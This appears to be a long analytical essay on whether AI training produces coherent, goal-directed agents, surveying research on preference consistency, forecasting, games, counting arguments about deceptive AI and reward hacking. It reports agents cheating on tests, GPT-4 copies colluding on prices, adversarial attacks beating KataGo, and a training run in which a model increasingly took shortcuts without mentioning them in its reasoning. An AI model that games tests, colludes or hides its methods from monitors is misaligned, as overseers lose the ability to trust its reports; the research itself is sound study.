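*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for offering an extended metaphor instead of a theory that data could refute. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares developers to breeders who choose the traits they want. Breeding fits pretraining and fine-tuning better than natural selection does, though breeders can select only for traits they can see.

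Hendrycks bases his prediction on competition between finished AI systems, which is closer to natural selection than training is. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper about the limits of this kind of reasoning, observes that people naturally expect alien intelligences to want domination because aliens may well have evolved by natural selection.

Pope's objection also weakens the optimistic argument from evolution. If human evolution is a poor guide to trained networks, then well-adapted animals are poor evidence that training will produce well-adapted AI systems.

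### Counting the possible networks

Some researchers worry about AI systems that would behave well in training only so that they could gain power later. One argument for expecting such systems is that many goals could motivate this behaviour, while relatively few would make a system genuinely well behaved. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope show that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never learn anything general.

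Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible answers, so a function picked at random from all those that fit the 992 problems would get a new one right about once in 20,000 tries. Actual networks generalize to new problems, so training clearly does not pick at random. In other experiments they describe, researchers showed that bad solutions exist by deliberately training networks that had nearly perfect scores on the training data but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoided these solutions, although many lay close to the ones it found.

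Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate part that holds its goal. They imagine a hospital system that generates many surgical plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the system might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. That plan would score well because of a weakness in the classifier, but the system would not be pursuing fewer lawsuits in any flexible or creative way.

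Joe Carlsmith, whose report Belrose and Pope criticize, prefers a looser version of the argument. He thinks that if there seem to be many ways for training to produce a deceptive system, and nobody has explained why it won't, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Belrose and Pope answer that people once made the same argument about networks that merely memorize their training data. The fact that networks generalized instead is good evidence about new problems that resemble the training data, but weaker evidence about situations that differ greatly from it.

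Their objection also limits the case against near-ideal agents. A network could be inconsistent on untested choices in far more ways than it could be consistent, but that doesn't make inconsistency likely. Training doesn't penalize inconsistency on those choices, which leaves open whether the network will be consistent on them.

### The six conditions at each stage

The table shows whether each stage meets the conditions for the selection argument. The ideal here is an agent that chooses well, not just a good predictor of text.

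| Condition | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ideal behaviour is available | Unknown: text may not contain it | Unknown: people may not be able to write or recognize it | Holds only if the network sometimes tries it |
| Training retains it | Holds for good predictions | Holds, though it may displace earlier skills | Holds partly: reward also reinforces mistakes in successful attempts |
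| The measure matches the ideal | Fails: it rewards human errors too | Fails where raters are wrong | Holds for reliable checks, fails for ones the network can fool |
| The ranking stays fixed | Holds: the text doesn't react | Holds for fixed examples and raters | Holds for fixed tasks, fails against opponents who adapt |
| There is enough time | Holds for common patterns, not rare ones | Unknown: this stage is usually short | Holds for common, costly faults, not rare ones |
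| New cases resemble the training cases | Fails when prediction becomes action | Unknown | Unknown |

Reinforcement learning comes closest to meeting the conditions, especially on tasks where answers can be checked reliably, such as writing formal proofs. A proof checker rejects a false step that might convince a human rater. But even a perfect record on proofs doesn't show that a system will make consistent choices about money or medicine.

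### Longer tasks and more reinforcement learning

In 2025 and 2026, developers relied more heavily on reinforcement learning and trained agents on longer tasks. Success in training therefore depends more on getting results and less on sounding like a person. Longer tasks also expose rare faults. An agent that makes a wasteful reversal once in 1,000 steps has about a 1 per cent chance of making one in a ten-step task, but an 86 per cent chance in a 2,000-step task. The theorems about world models also imply that an agent needs more accurate information about its environment to succeed at longer goals.

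But longer tasks make it harder to tell which step was at fault. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, a particular habit lowers its chance of success by one percentage point, and the only reward comes at the end. The agent would need about 20,000 attempts with the habit and 20,000 without it for the difference in success rates to be twice its typical random error. Scoring intermediate steps would help, but the scorer must then know which steps are good.

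Training on hard tasks can also reward the wrong behaviour. If an agent solves a problem in 0.1 per cent of attempts and passes the test by cheating in another 1 per cent, about 91 per cent of the rewarded attempts involve cheating. More training on that test would raise the agent's pass rate mainly by making it cheat more often.

Developers can limit how far into the future an action's effects count towards an agent's reward. The essay on decision theory describes a method called MONA, which rewards an agent for its current step and adds an overseer's judgement of the action, instead of rewarding everything that follows. This is meant to stop the agent from learning multi-step plans to manipulate its reward. An agent trained this way can work on a long project without any training pressure to maximize the final score. Longer tasks therefore increase the pressure towards ideal long-term planning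 only if developers reward the long-term result.

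## What tests of trained models show

Researchers can measure how close an agent comes to the ideal only if they know what an ideal agent would do, which is unknown for most tasks. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, chose tasks simple enough to calculate the ideal behavior. They trained small neural networks with memory on ten forecasting tasks and four gambling tasks, then compared them with Bayes-optimal agents. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with the correct probabilities for the situations it may face, updates them with Bayes' rule, and makes the choices with the highest expected reward.

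### Beliefs

In one type of task, the network is given the results of several coin tosses and predicts the next one. Suppose each round uses a new coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After three heads in four tosses, the ideal forecast for heads is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 67 per cent. Nobody programs this formula into the network, but any other forecast has a higher average loss, because two thirds of the training coins that start with three heads in four tosses land heads on the fifth.

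The gambling tasks also reward exploration. Suppose one slot machine pays 1 half the time, and another pays 1 with an unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A gambler with two pulls averages a total of 1 by playing the familiar machine twice. Trying the unknown machine first, and switching to the familiar one after a loss, averages about 1.08.

After training, the networks' forecasts and earnings were almost indistinguishable from the ideal agent's. Repeated training runs differed early on but ended with much the same behaviour. The networks differed internally from the ideal agent. The ideal agent needs only the numbers of heads and tails, so it treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads alike. A network may store the two sequences differently, and training puts no pressure on it to remove a difference that doesn't worsen its performance.

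This setting is about as favourable to the selection argument as any could be, and Mikulik and colleagues note that their result holds only if the network can represent the best policy and training can find it. The network's starting assumptions also come from its training. If someone later gave it ordinary coins, nearly all of them fair, it would still forecast a 67 per cent chance of heads after three heads in four tosses. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the training procedure and produced agents that were sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge, so even on simple tasks the kind of agent depends on the training.

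Nobody can calculate the ideal forecast of an election or a company's sales, so researchers compare AI systems with good human forecasters. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026, and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer result had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true lead could be around 6 points for either side. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the weaker bots' errors did not cancel out.

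On another test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI models probably now match people with an exceptional record of prediction. But *the copier line*, an analysis of the same test, finds that 442 of its 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A program that copied the price would therefore have outscored most of the field without forming any beliefs of its own. Current AI systems forecast about as well as skilled people, but this doesn't show how far either group is from the best possible forecast.

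### Preferences

The best-known evidence that language models are becoming coherent comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". To allow for noise, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicted that a model would choose x over y with probability

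Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the closer they are to a single ranking.

The fit improved with model size. Random choices between pairs of outcomes would produce a preference cycle in a quarter of all sets of three, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option a little over 60 per cent of the time.

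Developers did not necessarily want these preferences. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This fits the earlier point that coherence constrains goals very little.

One of the results is evidence of inconsistency, although Mazeika and colleagues don't present it that way. When models chose between money now and more money later, a hyperbolic discount curve, which also describes people's choices, fitted the choices of larger models better. Someone who divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months, would take $1,000 now over $1,080 in a month, because the later sum is worth only $982 to them. But they would choose $1,080 in 13 months over $1,000 in 12, because those sums are worth $470 and $455 to them. If they still apply the same curve after a year, they will prefer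 the $1,000 and might pay to reverse their earlier choice. Pretraining would be expected to reward this kind of human inconsistency.

#### Whether the ranking survives a change of wording

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the two outcomes in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always answers "A" therefore chooses each outcome half the time, and the method records it as indifferent. Sensitivity to order thus appears as weak preference, not as a contradiction. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) measured such sensitivity directly and found that leading models' cultural preferences were highly unstable when the question was presented differently.

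Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, help explain how a ranking can be stable while answers change. They asked twelve models to choose between investments described by expected return and risk. The models ranked investments consistently and rejected any that were strictly worse than another. But moving an option within the list could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, somewhat as a third food shifted the starlings' choices.

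A language model computes a score for each possible answer. At the usual setting, if one of two answers scores higher by d, the model picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Suppose reordering the options reduces d by 1. The probability falls from 99.3 to 98.2 per cent if d was 5, but from 62 to 38 per cent if d was 0.5, which reverses the preference. Tests with many choices in which one answer scores much higher will therefore show more consistency than tests with close scores.

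Moral dilemmas probably include more close choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of dilemmas each, varying the severity of the harm and the order of the options. In 36 of the 60 cases, a model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles, but in only 8 did it follow that ranking at least 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, with choices that fitted a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports its title result for models that infer a person's preferences from a written description. A system that buys things for people could therefore make inconsistent choices for them even if its own preferences were fully consistent.

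#### One ranking or several

Researchers usually treat contradictions in a model's preferences as random noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven models with public parameters. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The inconsistencies remained statistically significant for every model and task even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same.

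Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one of them each time. Suppose it uses each of these a third of the time:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Suppose a model chooses according to one of three rankings, each equally likely to be used: A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. These preferences form a cycle, even though each ranking is consistent. In tests, a mixture of rankings often predicted models' choices better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings needed varied by subject. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, it was one for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes.

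*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method on seven models and found that a single ranking predicted 94.4 per cent of choices it had not been fitted to. A model can do well on this measure and still fail Chawla and colleagues' test. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 60 per cent, and A over C 70 per cent. The ranking A, B, C correctly predicts the more common choice in every pair. But if the noise is the same for every option, the model should choose A over C at least 90 per cent of the time, so it fails Chawla and colleagues' test. Mazeika and colleagues' formula can still fit these numbers if the model's view of C varies much more than its views of A and B, but it can't fit the cycle involving the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

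The models also differ. Chawla and colleagues tested fairly small ones, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more consistent. Large models seem to have a mostly stable ranking of very different outcomes, but to rank close options much less reliably.

#### Whether models act on their preferences

Zhou and Ackerman also asked whether these rankings affect what models do. They had models write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which was sometimes one the model ranked highly and sometimes one it ranked low. Other models then compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcome. A win rate of 50 per cent means that the change made no difference:

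| Change to the instructions | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The models could clearly vary the quality of their work, but promising them an outcome they preferred didn't improve it. An ideal agent that cared about the outcomes and believed the promise would have tried harder when more was at stake. The result has other explanations, for example that the models always do their best on ordinary requests, or that they recognised the sponsor was imaginary. But the same models passed the usual tests of coherence, so the result still weakens the inference from consistent answers to goal-directed behaviour.

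### Consistency of action

An agent that fails may be pursuing the wrong result consistently, or it may be doing something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these by running the same model on the same task many times. In its simplest form, the calculation is

average squared error = bias² + variance,

where the bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and the variance measures how much the results differ from each other.

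Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of an AI system's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose a baker wants an oven at 200 degrees. A system that always sets it to 210 has a bias of 10 and a variance of 0, so its mean squared error is 100 and its incoherence is 0. A system that sets it to 190 half the time and 210 the other half is correct on average, so its bias is 0. Its variance and mean squared error are both 100, so its incoherence is 1.

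Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent. The online essay *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this may be due to the questions rather than the models, since a long argument can make more of the answers seem plausible.

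Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

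That doesn't mean larger models behave more erratically. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20, and a larger one has 4 and 6:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Large model | 4 | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Average of six attempts by the large model | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the large model's incoherence is three times as high as the small one's, even though the large model varies less. It adds that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent, and that larger Gemma 3 models from Google were less incoherent on four of five groups of questions. A reply on behalf of the "Hot Mess" paper accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the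 results imply for AI safety, especially for superintelligence. The objection seems right about model size, but it largely doesn't affect the finding about longer reasoning.

Averaging several attempts, the remedy in the last row of the table, reduces the variance without changing the bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with up to 32 attempts by o4-mini. Averaging works for answering questions, but an agent that has already sent a payment or deleted a file can't average that action with others.

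Variation between attempts also doesn't show whether each attempt was internally consistent. A model that picked one of several rankings at random at the start of each attempt and followed it throughout would look incoherent on this measure, even though it pursued a definite goal each time. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

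### Play against others

Poker programs are the best example of training that produces near-ideal play. In counterfactual regret minimization, a method from 2007, a program plays against itself many times and applies a rule much like regret matching at every decision. Because two-player poker is zero-sum, low regret brings the program's average strategy close to a Nash equilibrium.

In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues applied a version of this method to two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. A perfect opponent would win an average of less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand from their program. Results typically vary by about five big blinds a hand. If the opponent played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands, luck would still typically shift their average by about 0.0006 big blinds, so they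 could not be confident that they were ahead.

In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus, which learned by minimizing regret, beat professionals at six-player poker. Low regret doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium with that many players, so the method can work well even where the theorem that justifies it doesn't apply.

Nobody can calculate how much a perfect opponent would win against a Go program, so developers judge programs by their results. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In work published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat it, and that program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. Human amateurs could beat the attacking program. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did nothing to save the ring until it was too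 late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

Games that KataGo played against itself rarely contained such rings, so training did little to improve how it handled them. If one opponent in 10,000 used the attack, KataGo's overall win rate would fall by only about 0.01 percentage points. The poker method, by contrast, reduces regret at every decision, including those that the program's own play would seldom reach.

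Tom Tseng and colleagues reported in 2024 on three defences against this attack: training KataGo on examples of it, training KataGo repeatedly against new attackers, and building a Go program from a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the original attack. An excellent record against ordinary opponents is therefore weak evidence that a program is close to equilibrium.

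Most well-known studies of language models in games tested models that are now old. Chanwoo Park and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 kept its regret low in many repeated decisions and games, but failed in some simple cases. Elif Akata and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 did badly in a game where two players want to choose the same thing but have different favourites. It kept choosing its own favourite, even when its partner alternated between the two options.

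Suppose GPT-4 earns 10 points when it and its partner both choose GPT-4's favourite option, 7 when they both choose the partner's, and nothing when they choose differently. If the partner alternates, GPT-4 averages 5 points a round by always choosing its favourite. No other fixed action would earn more, so it has no regret by that measure, as in the earlier matching-pennies example, but alternating with the partner would average 8.5. When asked, GPT-4 could predict the alternation, and it did better if it made a prediction before choosing. It had an accurate belief but didn't use it, and a test of forecasting alone would not detect this failure.

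Sara Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a price-setter in 2024. Competing copies settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

### When training acts on the measurement

Researchers often read a model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a task properly or took a shortcut, such as exploiting a weakness in the test. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) is Google's account of how it trained and tested its latest model. The full *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the written reasoning too.

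According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning might therefore have wrongly concluded that the problem was going away. In a similar run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

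The same could happen to tests of coherence. If developers rewarded models for choosing consistently between pairs of hypothetical outcomes, the models would probably produce fewer cycles on those questions, whether or not their other choices became more consistent.

### What the tests can tell apart

Few of these experiments isolate the effect of training pressure. The models of different sizes that Mazeika and colleagues compare also differ in their data and later training. Larger models might be more consistent because raters rewarded consistency, or because they are better at imitating consistent writers. Mikulik and colleagues followed the same networks from the start of training to the end, so their experiment shows that training caused near-ideal behaviour, but only on tasks involving coins, slot machines and the like. Buchanan and Foster could train a model to have whichever attitude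 to risk they chose, which suggests that its preferences depend on what developers reward and that training does not push every model towards the same preferences.

Hypothetical choices also can't distinguish a model that prefers an outcome from one that predicts what a helpful assistant would say it prefers, because both give the same answers. Tests with consequences, such as Zhou and Ackerman's competition, distinguish the two better, provided the model believes the consequences are real.

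Rare faults are the hardest to rule out. If a tester checks 1,000 randomly chosen sets of three options and finds no cycles, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, which would make at least one cycle very likely over a long task. Searching for faults deliberately is more efficient, as the attacks on KataGo showed, but a search may find nothing only because the attacker was not good enough.
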